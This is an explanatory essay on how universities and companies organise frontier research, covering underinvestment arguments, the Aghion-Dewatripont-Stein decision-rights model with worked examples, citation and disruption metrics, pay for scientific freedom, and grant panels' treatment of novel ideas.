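# Universities and Companies as Organisers of Frontier Technology Research

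## Universities, companies and what sets them apart as research organisations

Most new technology depends on research at universities and companies. University scientists teach, choose most of their own research problems and publish what they find. Companies employ scientists to work on problems that managers select, hoping to develop products that will repay the cost.

Companies spend far more on research and development than universities do. In the United States, businesses carried out 77% of it in 2024 and paid for 75%, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. Most of the money goes into late-stage work. Of the $937 billion the country spent in 2023, $625 billion went to experimental development, which turns knowledge into products and processes, $174 billion to applied research and $138 billion to basic research, according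 to NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science and engineering. Universities matter most in basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a clear application. They performed 44.7% of it in 2022, but companies are gaining share. Jerry Coughter, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, puts the universities' share at 54% in 2011 and 2012.

### Five differences

The table shows the two arrangements in their pure form. "Decision rights" means the authority to choose which research problems people work on and which methods they use.

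| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds decision rights | Mostly the individual scientist | Owners and managers |
| Who pays | Governments, the university itself, charities, some companies | The company, from sales or investors' money |
| Who judges results | Other specialists in the field | Managers, then customers and investors |
| What a researcher gains by success | Credit for the discovery, a permanent post, further grants | Pay, promotion, shares that rise in value |
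| Who may use the result | Anyone, once it is in print | The company and those it licenses |

University scientists have freedom, but they must constantly persuade other scientists. To pay for staff and equipment, a professor writes a proposal to a public agency or a foundation, and a panel of specialists ranks it against rival proposals. The winners receive grants, usually for a few years. When the work is done, a journal editor asks a few experts to review the manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Both the ranking of proposals and the review of manuscripts are forms of peer review. After some years on probation, a scientist whose record satisfies colleagues and outside experts typically earns tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for grave reasons. Tenure protects people who take up unpopular problems, but to get it they must first satisfy the same peers whose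 opinions they may later dispute.

University research is largely publicly funded. American universities spent $117.7 billion on research in the 2024 fiscal year, of which 55% came from the federal government, about 26% from the universities' own funds and 5.4% from business, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). So a professor may be free to choose any problem but unable to afford to work on most of them without a grant panel's approval.

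Company scientists work for a salary, often with shares or share options, and a manager can move them to another project or close the one they are on. The company has two main ways to keep the value of what they find. A patent gives it the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description. Secrecy has no time limit but offers no protection if a rival makes the same discovery. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, describe how Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, used both. Its scientists made the first transistor in late December 1947. The company filed for a patent in February 1948 and kept the device secret for about seven months, until just before its inventors published in the *Physical Review*. It had reason to be cautious, because by one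 estimate about twenty-five other organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing that one was possible.

The inventors wanted scientific credit as well as a patent for their employer, so their case does not fit the table neatly. Practice varies a great deal among both companies and universities. *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (David, 2003) lists several reasons why companies let their scientists publish: to keep up with the research frontier, to hear early of promising ideas, and to recruit young researchers who want a public reputation. Universities also take out patents. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) cites a rise in patents granted to American university scientists from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998. The great majority of university research is in fields such as oncology and computer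 science, where practical application helps to define the subject, according to *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (Nelson, 2006). At Johns Hopkins, which has the largest research budget of any American university, more than 60% of research spending in 2024 went through the Applied Physics Laboratory, which works largely for the military.

### Why companies underinvest in research

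The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, argued that companies left to themselves will spend too little on research, especially basic research. Both were then connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their argument became the standard reason for taxpayers to fund research even though companies can patent inventions and keep secrets.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) derived this from three properties of research. One is risk, because nobody can predict what an investigation will find. Insurers won't cover failure, because an insured inventor has less incentive to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can insure itself, but only imperfectly.

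Another problem is weak appropriability, which means that whoever makes a discovery can capture only part of its value. Using an idea tends to reveal it, and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. Ideas are also hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they need not pay for it. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Every user of the metal benefits from that finding, as does every inventor who tests related metals because of it, and no workable patent law could let the discoverer charge them all.

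The last property is that information can be reused at almost no cost, so ideally everyone would have it free. But inventors would then earn nothing from it, and charging any price keeps some users away.

Arrow showed that this last problem remains even if an inventor can collect every royalty due. Suppose, for example, that buyers take 100 − *p* units of a good at price *p*, and that an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 50 to 40. In a competitive industry, the inventor can charge a royalty of 10 on each of the 50 units sold, and so earns 500. If the good sold at its new cost of 40, buyers would purchase ten more units and gain 550 in total, so the inventor's reward is less than the possible benefit. A monopolist safe from new entrants would gain only 275 from the same invention, because its profit would rise from 625 to 900. When an invention is big enough that the most profitable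 price is below the old one, buyers keep part of the gain, and Arrow tentatively saw in this a bias against major inventions.

Basic research suffers most from this, because its results are useful mainly for other research. A company can profit from them only by keeping them from others, which slows everyone else's research.

Kealey and Ricketts (2014) question whether research is a pure public good, something that many can use at once and nobody can be shut out of. They have a point, and Barba Navaretti and colleagues concede much of it: patents and secrecy do shut people out, and moving a technology to a new setting often costs a good deal. Where copying is expensive, the originator keeps a lead and has more reason to invest. David answers that the dispute is about how much research companies will fund. They will pay for some open-ended research, but less than they would if they could capture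 all its benefits, and they are liable to cut it when existing products need attention. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the shortfall is, and Arrow already thought that the returns on past research would be very hard to work out.

### From a subsidy to a university

The underinvestment argument supports public funding for research but does not settle who should receive it. A government could pay companies, as the US military did under contracts that covered a firm's costs plus a fixed fee. Arrow was open to this and to other arrangements, including research institutes financed by industry or philanthropy and contracts with individual inventors. Universities enter the argument mainly because they already did much of the basic research, and Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident". Aghion and colleagues similarly argue that weak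 appropriability explains why basic research needs a subsidy, but explains less clearly why the work should happen in a university instead of a private corporation. They base their own answer on decision rights, since a university can commit to leaving scientists in control of their work.

Nelson later came to think that "market failure" was at best an incomplete explanation of universities, because one can learn little about how one institution works from the fact that another works badly. The 1959 article had already given a separate reason for preferring universities: both the motives of university researchers and common beliefs about what universities are for encouraged open publication.

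In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), Dasgupta and David made openness the centre of a theory they had begun in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985). They treat science and technology as two communities with different rules about what to do with a finding. Members of the science community disclose it, while members of the technology community try to earn money from it. Neither subject matter nor the source of funds determines which community research belongs to. In the 1996 restatement by Barba Navaretti and colleagues, a military laboratory that keeps its results secret belongs to technology even though taxpayers pay for it.

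The theory starts from the problem of how to pay scientists when outsiders cannot see how hard they have worked and a poor result may only mean bad luck. Paying for effort would reward people who only claim to be trying, while paying only for results would put all the risk on scientists, who may spend years on a problem and fail. A sensible contract therefore combines fixed pay, such as a salary for teaching, with variable pay that depends on success. Arrow's "lucky accident" is thus more significant in the restatement than it was for Arrow, because teaching provides the fixed part.

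The variable part goes to whoever is first. David compares research with mining, where a second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first. A second paper reporting the same finding adds little beyond a check on the earlier one. A runner-up could also copy the winner and claim to have made the discovery independently. So scientists give the credit to the first discoverer, a rule they call priority. To claim priority, a scientist has to publish, and once the finding is in print, other people can test it and build on it. The rule both rewards effort and brings results into the open, without anyone having to sell anything. But a scientist who gives away a result cannot live on its proceeds, so the system depends on outside money.

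The system also has drawbacks. Scientists hold back partial results for fear that a rival will finish first, and they have little reason to document their data for others. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1994 article *Toward a new economics of science*, society does not care who makes a discovery, while the contestants care very much. Competing teams also tend to pick projects that are too similar. Barba Navaretti and colleagues see this tendency in both communities and consider it a reason to keep both, since their different goals should lead them to different projects.

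Strictly speaking, the theory justifies a way of rewarding people. A company laboratory or a charitable institute could adopt it by paying salaries, letting scientists publish and promoting those who make discoveries first. Universities have two practical advantages. Teaching helps to pay the salaries, and students who leave for industry take unwritten laboratory know-how with them.

### Direction, speed and the textbook position

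An arrangement can be good for the direction of research but poor for its speed, or the reverse. Direction means which questions and approaches a field pursues, and how many different ones. Speed means how quickly a chosen line moves from first idea to working result or product. If twenty chemists who want a better battery all work on one material, they will probably find out sooner whether it can be made to work. If they divide among five materials, each line moves more slowly, but the group is less likely to miss the best one. Arrow's reason for preferring variety at the start was that nobody yet has good grounds for ranking the alternatives, so it is better to try many and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in.

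Variety is hardest to maintain when most experts already agree. A textbook position is a view that most specialists in a field accept and teach, whether or not it is correct. Chinese astronomers, for example, recorded sunspots from the first century. Barba Navaretti and colleagues, drawing on the historian Joseph Needham, note that medieval European scholars could not have used such reports, because they believed the Sun was a perfect body and so could not have spots. The term is not a criticism, since most textbook positions in a mature science are probably right and most challenges to them wrong. This makes the few good challenges hard to recognise.

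### How researchers measure impact, novelty and disruption

Much of the evidence on universities and companies comes from counting citations, the references that papers and patents make to earlier work. The simplest measure, citation impact, is the number of later works that cite a paper, preferably compared with others of the same age and field. It measures attention rather than quality or practical use, so a famous mistake can have many citations, a good idea may go uncited for decades, and an engineer who builds a product on a result without writing a paper adds no citations.

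Novelty, or atypicality, refers to how unusual a paper's combination of sources is. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) describes the best-known measure, which compares how often each pair of journals in a paper's reference list occurs across the literature with how often it would occur by chance. A paper counts as novel if its rarest pairs are very rare. But a paper can score well by spanning two disciplines without containing a new idea, and self-citations or references missing from databases distort the result. Newer methods use the text instead. Zhao and colleagues measure how far apart in meaning the methods, tools, datasets and metrics named in a document are, which lets them put papers and patents on one scale. Neither approach shows whether a combination is fruitful.

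The disruption index uses later citations to measure whether a paper made older work unnecessary or extended it. Later authors should cite only the paper in the first case, and both the paper and the older work in the second. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The index is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), and runs from −1 to 1. If the three groups contain 60, 20 and 20 papers, the index is 0.4.

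If a database is missing a paper's reference list, *b* and *c* in the formula are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. This flaw matters in the dispute over whether science has become less disruptive. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, of which the large majority report a decline, including some that use no citations. Critics have blamed the trend on papers without recorded references, and one study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 found that it was indistinguishable from noise after statistical controls. Three of the list's five authors also wrote the 2023 paper that started the dispute, so their dismissal of the critics deserves some caution, but declines measured without citations are harder to attribute to missing references.

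All of these indexes rely on documents. A company that keeps its best idea secret gets no credit for it, so measuring research by papers and patents compares what universities publish with what companies choose to release.

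## Who chooses the research: freedom against direction

If patents worked perfectly, a company could earn the full value of its discoveries, and Arrow's case for subsidising research would be much weaker. Aghion and colleagues asked whether universities would still have a purpose then. In their 2008 model, a university can sell an idea to a company at any stage of its development, and the buyer gets exclusive use of it. The two organisations differ only in who has the right to choose what scientists work on, and scientists will accept lower pay to keep that right.

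The paper opens with the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with $10 billion, so keeping every scientist on the job matters most. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will all succeed, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million. If a scientist costs $200,000 a year in a company and $100,000 in a university, the saving at this stage may be worth more than the manager's control.

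### The rule for a single stage

A line of research has *k* stages, all of which must succeed to produce a product worth *V*. At each stage, a scientist can follow the useful path, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative path, which does not advance the product. Scientists discover which path they prefer only after studying the idea, and they prefer the useful one with probability *α*.

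A scientist who can always follow the preferred path will work for *R*, the wage available in some other job (the paper's example is driving a taxi). A university allows this, so it pays *R*. The scientist wants an extra *z* for having to follow the other path. A company always orders the useful path, which the scientist will dislike with probability 1 − *α*, so it has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*.

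Suppose one scientist works on the last stage. The expected gain, after wages, is:

- in a university, *αpV* − *R*
- in a company, *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*), so the company does better exactly when *pV* > *z*. This condition does not depend on *R* or *α*. The arrangements produce different results only when the scientist would rather do something else, and in that case the manager's order gains *pV* and costs *z*.

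The same rule applies to earlier stages if we replace *V* with *W*, the value of the idea once the stage has succeeded. *W* is smaller the further the idea is from a product, because more stages could still fail and more wages have yet to be paid. So if a university is the better place for one stage, it is also the better place for every earlier stage.

This holds even if some stages are much harder than others. A very hard stage ahead lowers the value of the idea now, so a company should not take on the research yet, and would not have to hand it back to a university on reaching that stage.

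The company should take over a line of research sooner if the product is more valuable or if scientists object less to being directed. If the line has enough stages, no company will start it, because each added stage reduces the chance of reaching the product while the first scientist still wants a full wage.

### Working backwards through four stages

Suppose a line of research has four stages, with *R* = 0, *z* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *p* = 0.5 and *V* = 10. University scientists are paid nothing and company scientists are paid 0.5 each. At stage 4, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 in a company and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 in a university. The company's payoff is higher, so an idea that has reached stage 4 is worth 4.5, which is therefore the payoff for completing stage 3.

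| Stage | Value if the stage succeeds | Expected gain in a university | Expected gain in a company | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Company |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 1.75 | Company |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.438 | 0.375 | University |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.109 | −0.281 | University |

The best plan is to do stages 1 and 2 in a university and then sell the idea. A company that had to do all four stages itself would never start, because its one-in-sixteen chance of a product would be worth 0.625 on average, less than the about 0.94 it would expect to spend on wages.

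But a company would buy the idea after stage 1, when it could expect to make 0.375 from it. If the university sells then, the line moves one stage too soon, and its value at the outset falls from 0.109 to 0.094. This is early privatisation, in which a research line moves from university to company sooner than is best for society. To model it, Aghion and colleagues assume, as an extreme case for comparison, that the technology transfer office, which sells the university's patents, accepts any bid above zero.

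A university that waited would have a one-in-four chance of selling the idea for 1.75 after stage 2, which is worth more on average than 0.375 now. But unsold results in the model are published, so another university might complete stage 2 and make the sale. A university office that considers only its own income therefore has a reason to take the first offer.

Early privatisation in this example doubles the chance of a product, from 1 in 64 to 1 in 32, because company scientists stay on the useful path. The loss comes from wages, which rise by slightly more than the expected revenue. Someone who cared only about getting the product would prefer early privatisation.

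The damage can be worse if university scientists must also be paid. With *R* at 0.07, the research line is barely worth starting even under the best plan. If the agency funding the university expects an early sale, it will also expect an overall loss and may not fund the first stage.

### When the number of scientists can vary

If each stage has only one scientist, early privatisation cannot lower a research line's chance of success once the line has begun. Aghion and colleagues found that it can lower that chance when employers choose how many scientists to hire. In this version of the model, each scientist on the useful path has an independent chance *p* of success, so the probability that at least one of *n* scientists succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company hires until one more scientist would cost more than the added chance of success is worth.

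Their own example has eight stages, with *p* = 0.1 and *V* = 100, and keeps *R* = 0, *z* = 1 and *α* = 0.5. Under the best plan, the university does the first three stages and a company does the other five, which gives the line a 0.078 probability of success and an expected value of 2.08. Under early privatisation, the university does only the first stage, and the probability falls to 0.044 and the expected value to 0.06.

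Most of the difference comes from stages 2 and 3. At stage 2 the product is so far off that a company hires only about two scientists, who succeed with probability 0.20. Scientists cost the university nothing, so it can put an unlimited number of them on the problem, and they succeed whenever they like the useful path, which is the case half the time.

No real university has an unlimited supply of free scientists. The example shows that selling too soon can reduce the chance of success, but it's a poor guide to how large the reduction would be in practice.

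### Side paths that become new lines

In the model so far, a scientist who leaves the useful path achieves nothing. In the branching version, such a scientist sometimes has an idea that starts new lines of research. These are worth pursuing at university wages, but they are so far from a product that they would lose money at company wages. A company therefore keeps all its scientists on the original line, however many new ones they might have started.

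The company should now take over only when *pW* > *z* + *B*, where *B* is the average value of the new lines that a scientist on the alternative path would start. A company ignores *B*, so it is willing to buy just as early as before. The gap between the earliest possible sale and the best time to sell can therefore only widen.

How much this matters depends on how valuable the side paths are. In the four-stage example, stage 3 would belong in a university only if *B* were above 1.25. A new line like the original is worth 0.109 when it starts, so the undirected scientist would have to start more than eleven of them on average to reach that value. The effect is therefore large only where a few side paths are worth far more than the work they came from. That reasonably describes some basic science, but the model assumes it rather than explaining it.

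The 2005 working paper by Aghion and colleagues applies the idea to Myriad, a biotechnology company that held more than a dozen patents covering two breast cancer genes. Even with exclusive rights, a company might not pursue every valuable use of those genes. Suppose one project is two stages from a product and another is five stages away. The longer project might be more valuable at university wages but lose money at Myriad's higher wages. Myriad would then put all its scientists on the shorter one. If the genes had stayed open to everyone, university scientists would probably have made some progress on both.

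This choice between projects is hypothetical, and the working paper does not show that Myriad faced it. Myriad could also have licensed the longer project to a university. The 2008 paper assumes that companies cannot sell such projects back to universities for anything near their full value, because universities would know less about the projects than the seller and each would rather another university paid. If licensing were easy, much of the loss from branching would disappear.

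In support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 companies backed by venture capital. Only one changed its main line of business between its first business plan and three years after listing on the stock market. They call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that because the sample leaves out every company that failed before listing. Williams (2015) points to a more direct test in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that test, economists followed research on genetically engineered mice after companies' control over the mice loosened.

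### Relaxed managers and steered professors

The basic model assumes that managers always know which route is useful, but the 2005 working paper also considers a case in which they don't. Two routes look possible, and only the scientists can see which is better. A manager will order the route that seemed more promising at the start, so nobody learns whether the other would have worked. University scientists are free to try either, and their findings help managers give better orders later. In this case, the advantage of freedom comes from scientists' knowledge as well as their lower cost.

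In the 2008 paper's model, managers decide how much effort to put into learning about a project, and they cannot direct scientists without that effort. The probability that a manager becomes informed and takes control is (1 − *α*)*pW*/*θ*, where *θ* measures how hard it is to learn. In the four-stage example with *θ* = 5, the probability is 50% at the last stage and 14% at the one before. Companies should therefore become stricter as a project gets closer to a product, and pay should rise as freedom falls. The paper mentions 3M and Google, which apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own research.

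Universities can also direct research a little by offering prizes for useful work. Suppose that a scientist who prefers another path is equally likely to mind the useful one slightly, with *z* at 0.2, or a great deal, with *z* at 1.8. In the four-stage example, a prize of 0.2 would raise the chance of useful work from 50% to 75%. It would cost 0.15 on average, because the university must also pay scientists who would have chosen the useful path anyway. To get everyone onto that path, the university would have to offer 1.8, whereas a company could hire an obedient scientist for 0.5. Small prizes therefore make sense in a university, but large ones cost more than employing scientists who take orders.

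Public agencies try something similar when they reserve grants for particular topics. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the chosen subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate that they would want about $4 million in expected funding to change their work by 30%, more than any of the agency's common grants provides.

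That money pays for research and is not income, so it can't be read as an estimate of *z*. Much of the reluctance may also come from years of specialised training, which would make changing subject hard even for someone who didn't mind being told what to do. Still, the finding fits the model's claim that directing university scientists with money is expensive. Even so, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

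### What scientists pay for freedom

The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. This is hard to check by comparing different people's salaries, because the best scientists often get both more freedom and more money. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided the problem by comparing job offers made to the same person.

Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral position at leading universities and medical centres. The main sample has 164 job offers to 66 people. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the scientist could continue existing research.

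Across the whole sample, employers that were more open to science appeared to pay slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, the more open employers paid less. Williams gives the main estimate as −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, or about 17% less, which the lectures round to 20%. The pattern held when Stern looked only at offers from non-university employers. Jobs that let scientists choose their own projects also paid less.

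The sample is small and covers only early-career scientists in one field. Young scientists might also accept lower pay because publications will help them get better jobs later, rather than because they value freedom itself. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach investigated the reasons by asking 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would want from companies that allowed or restricted publishing but were otherwise alike. The answers varied widely: some respondents would have given up publishing without extra pay, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. Those who valued publishing mainly for its effect on their job prospects wanted less compensation for giving it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and more able scientists wanted more.

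These differences matter because the model gives every scientist the same *z*. A company that can recruit people who don't mind orders needs to pay them little extra, although it may struggle to hire the best scientists that way. But Aghion and colleagues note that Stern's comparison leaves out scientists who would refuse a company job at any salary, so the measured gap understates what freedom is worth to scientists as a whole.

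A university pays *R* for a scientist who does useful work with probability *α*, so useful work costs it *R*/*α*. A company pays *R* + (1 − *α*)*z* for a scientist who always does useful work. In the version with a single line of research, the university is the better place for an early stage only if useful work costs less there, which simplifies to *αz* > *R*. If universities pay 20% less than companies, their scientists must therefore choose useful work more than 80% of the time. If they pay 30% less, their scientists must choose it more than 70% of the time.

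In both numerical examples, *α* is only 0.5, and universities are the better choice in the early stages because their scientists are unpaid. With real salaries, a university whose scientists were useful half the time would have to pay less than half what a company pays to keep that advantage. Stern estimates a much smaller pay gap. The gap alone therefore justifies universities only if professors mostly choose useful work without being told to. The case for universities would be stronger if the basic model included the cost of company supervisors, or if side paths proved valuable.

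Another important assumption is that all the scientists at a given stage like the same path. If their tastes were completely independent, a large university department could rely on a steady fraction *α* of its members doing useful work. Whichever organisation had the lower wage bill would then be better at every stage, and there would be no reason to move from one to the other as a product came closer. Aghion and colleagues say some shared taste is enough to restore the result, and it's plausible that scientists in one field find the same problems attractive.

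### When equipment costs more than scientists

Wages are the only cost in the model. A manager can force scientists onto the useful path by buying laboratory equipment that is no good for anything else, but this equipment is free in the model.

Suppose instead that each scientist needs equipment costing *c*, whoever the employer is. The university now has a role only if *αz* > *R* + *c*. If a university scientist earns 80 and a company scientist earns 100, then without equipment the university scientist has to be useful more than 80% of the time. If each also needs equipment costing 100, the totals are 180 and 200, and the threshold rises to 90%. With equipment costing 900, it is 98%. The threshold rises because a university scientist who works on something else wastes the equipment as well as the salary, and the university's saving on wages becomes too small a share of the total to matter.

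Once *c* is large enough to break the condition, a company does better at every stage worth paying for. Under the model, there is then no reason to start a single line in a university. But companies may not take up the early stages either, because equipment costs make long lines less attractive to everyone. In the four-stage example, equipment costing just 0.1 per stage would make the line not worth starting anywhere.

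Much of modern AI research fits this description. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, point out that few universities can match what companies spend on data, specialised hardware and large-scale computing. The argument from cheap academic labour is stronger for mathematics, or for AI research that needs only a small computer. A government could buy large machines for universities to share, but whoever decided who could use them would hold some of the decision rights that scientists have in the model.

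Side paths can still justify university research with costly equipment if they are valuable enough to cover the cost of the equipment scientists use to explore them.

### Whether a company can promise freedom

In the model, a company cannot credibly promise to leave its scientists alone, as universities do. The company and the scientist agree on a salary first, and the manager decides afterwards how closely to supervise the work. Because the salary is already fixed, the scientist's discomfort no longer costs the company anything, so the manager interferes more than the two sides would have agreed to beforehand.

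In the version with relaxed managers, a manager at stage 3 of the four-stage example with *θ* = 5 takes control 14% of the time. The company's expected gain is 0.699, compared with 0.719 for a university. If the manager could make a binding promise, the best choice would be to take control about 4% of the time, which would raise the company's expected gain to 0.724. A company that could bind itself would never do worse than a university, since it could always promise complete freedom, so in this version of the model universities are useful only because companies can't make such promises.

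Aghion and colleagues think universities can credibly promise researchers freedom to choose their projects because deans and university presidents earn nothing extra when research is profitable, so they have little reason to interfere. Tenure strengthens the promise. *Why Academic Freedom?* (2010), a post on Organizations and Markets, a blog about the economics of organisations, notes that the model's definition of academia does not imply public funding. A privately endowed institute whose managers had no share in the profits could make the same promise.

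Companies seem able to credibly promise at least some freedom. Stern found that science-oriented jobs paid less even among non-academic offers, and scientists would be unlikely to accept less money for promises they thought were empty. Sauermann and Roach note that a significant number of companies allow publication and also reward it. Companies have a reason to keep such promises, because breaking them would make it harder to recruit.

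These promises are fairly easy to check, however, because a scientist soon finds out whether the company will let a paper appear. A promise to let someone spend ten years on a problem of their own choosing is much harder to enforce, and the company is more tempted to break it when part of the work starts to look profitable. The assumption that companies cannot commit at all is therefore too strong, but it is believable that they can promise freedom only for a while, whereas universities with tenure can promise it for a career.

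Even tenure does not guarantee money for a project. Real professors still depend on grant panels, which the model leaves out.

### Lost freedom or competition for talent

In the model, higher company pay compensates researchers for lost freedom. Companies might instead pay more to compete for a small number of very able people. Evidence from the AI labour market suggests that competition explains much of the pay gap in that field. Akcigit and colleagues found that moving from a university to industry raised AI researchers' earnings by 63% compared with moving between universities, against 23% for scientists in general. It seems unlikely that AI researchers value freedom so much more than other scientists do that this would explain the difference.

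Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) give another reason to think so in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Employers can take an accepted paper as evidence of its author's ability, but there is no obvious reason why acceptance would make the author more willing to take direction.

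In the model, potential scientists are in unlimited supply and would otherwise take ordinary jobs outside research. An AI researcher's alternative to a university post, however, is often a job at a technology company, so competition between those companies raises *R*, the pay a university must offer to keep its scientists. The university has a role in the single-line version only while *αz* > *R*, so a higher *R* weakens its position even if scientists value their freedom as much as before. A large pay gap supports the model only to the extent that scientists could take the higher salary but turn it down for freedom.

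## How each system treats a challenge to the accepted view

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a university scientist who prefers another line of research simply pursues it. Real scientists who think the accepted view is wrong also need others to fund the work, employ them while they do it, publish the result and eventually agree with it.

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They unanimously opposed the third, a plan to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find the matching sequence in the cell's DNA. They awarded the grant but urged Capecchi to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing the funding would end if it failed. Within four years there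 was strong evidence that the method worked, and the review of his next application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use the story in *Incentives and Creativity* to ask whether ordinary grants discourage such risks.

Capecchi could ignore the panel because he had already won the money with two conventional projects. Most dissenters have to persuade someone at every step, and the people they have to persuade differ between universities and companies.

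| Step | In a university | In a company |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A panel of specialists, who want early results and a good record | One manager or investor, who wants a demonstration and a route to profit |
| Employment | The department and outside experts, who read papers and count citations | The manager or founder who is hiring, who wants useful skills |
| Publication | An editor and a few reviewers, who want data or a proof | Often nobody, since the company may not publish |
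| Reward | Other specialists, who must accept the finding before they give credit for it | Customers, or investors who buy the company's shares |

### Grant panels and very new ideas

A grant panel judges work that nobody has done yet, so its members must rely on what they already know. If the accepted view is wrong, that knowledge will mislead them.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) measured how reviewers respond to novelty in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, on a scale of 1 to 10, without seeing the applicants' names. A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and a proposal's novelty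 score was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

The most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. That is a large gap, since the average score was 5.7 and the standard deviation 2.6. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the rest, a little more novelty raised the score.

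This estimate is less secure than the random assignment of reviewers might suggest, because the novelty of the proposals was not randomised. It rests on 689 of the 2,130 scores, and the penalty appears only after adjustments for topic, the applicant's record and features such as the number of figures. Without these adjustments, the penalty is 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals were in fact less promising. A proposal can also combine two subjects in a new way without contradicting anyone, so the penalty for openly disagreeing with the accepted view could be larger or smaller.

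The experiment casts doubt on one common explanation, that specialists mark down rivals to protect their own theories. Reviewers who had published on these diseases gave scores about 0.4 points lower, but reviewers whose own work was close to a proposal were no harder on novel proposals than other reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults in anything near their own subject, and that reviewers of all kinds misread ideas that don't fit what they know. If they are right, hiding names and excluding competitors will not help much.

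A rejection can end a line of research. Boudreau and colleagues cite figures showing that the NIH funded fewer than one in six applications, and that applicants gave up between a third and a half of rejected projects. A dissenter who wins a grant but turns out to be wrong will have little to show when the grant comes up for renewal.

### Slow recognition and the tenure decision

Once the work is done, a dissenter can show reviewers results instead of a plan. However, *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (Information Matters, 2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications, reports that journals spend more time on more novel papers. Reviewers sometimes reject a whole approach for years, as neural-network researchers found.

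In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed about 660,000 papers from every field of science for fifteen years after their publication in 2001. They scored each paper's novelty by looking in its reference list for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Of these papers, 89% had no new pairs. The most important comparison is between that group and the "highly novel" papers, which scored in the top 1% of their subject.

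Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1%, but also 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth rather than in the middle.

Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% by citations when citations were counted for less than three years, and they gained an advantage only from the fourth year. In their own field they were at a disadvantage for seven years and never gained a clear lead. Their advantage came from other fields, where their odds of being among the most cited were 95% higher. They also appeared in less prominent journals, with an impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) about 17% lower than that of comparable papers.

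These delays are a problem for anyone without tenure. American universities usually decide on tenure after about six years, when most of a young scientist's papers are only a few years old. The scientist's department and outside experts make the decision, and most of them come from the field that is slowest to recognise novel work. A scientist who correctly challenged the textbook could still look like a failure to them, and those who are denied tenure normally have to leave.

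After tenure, a scientist who makes a mistaken challenge can lose grants, students and standing, but not the job. The safest plan is therefore to work within the accepted view until tenure and dispute it afterwards. But by then many people will have built their reputations on that view.

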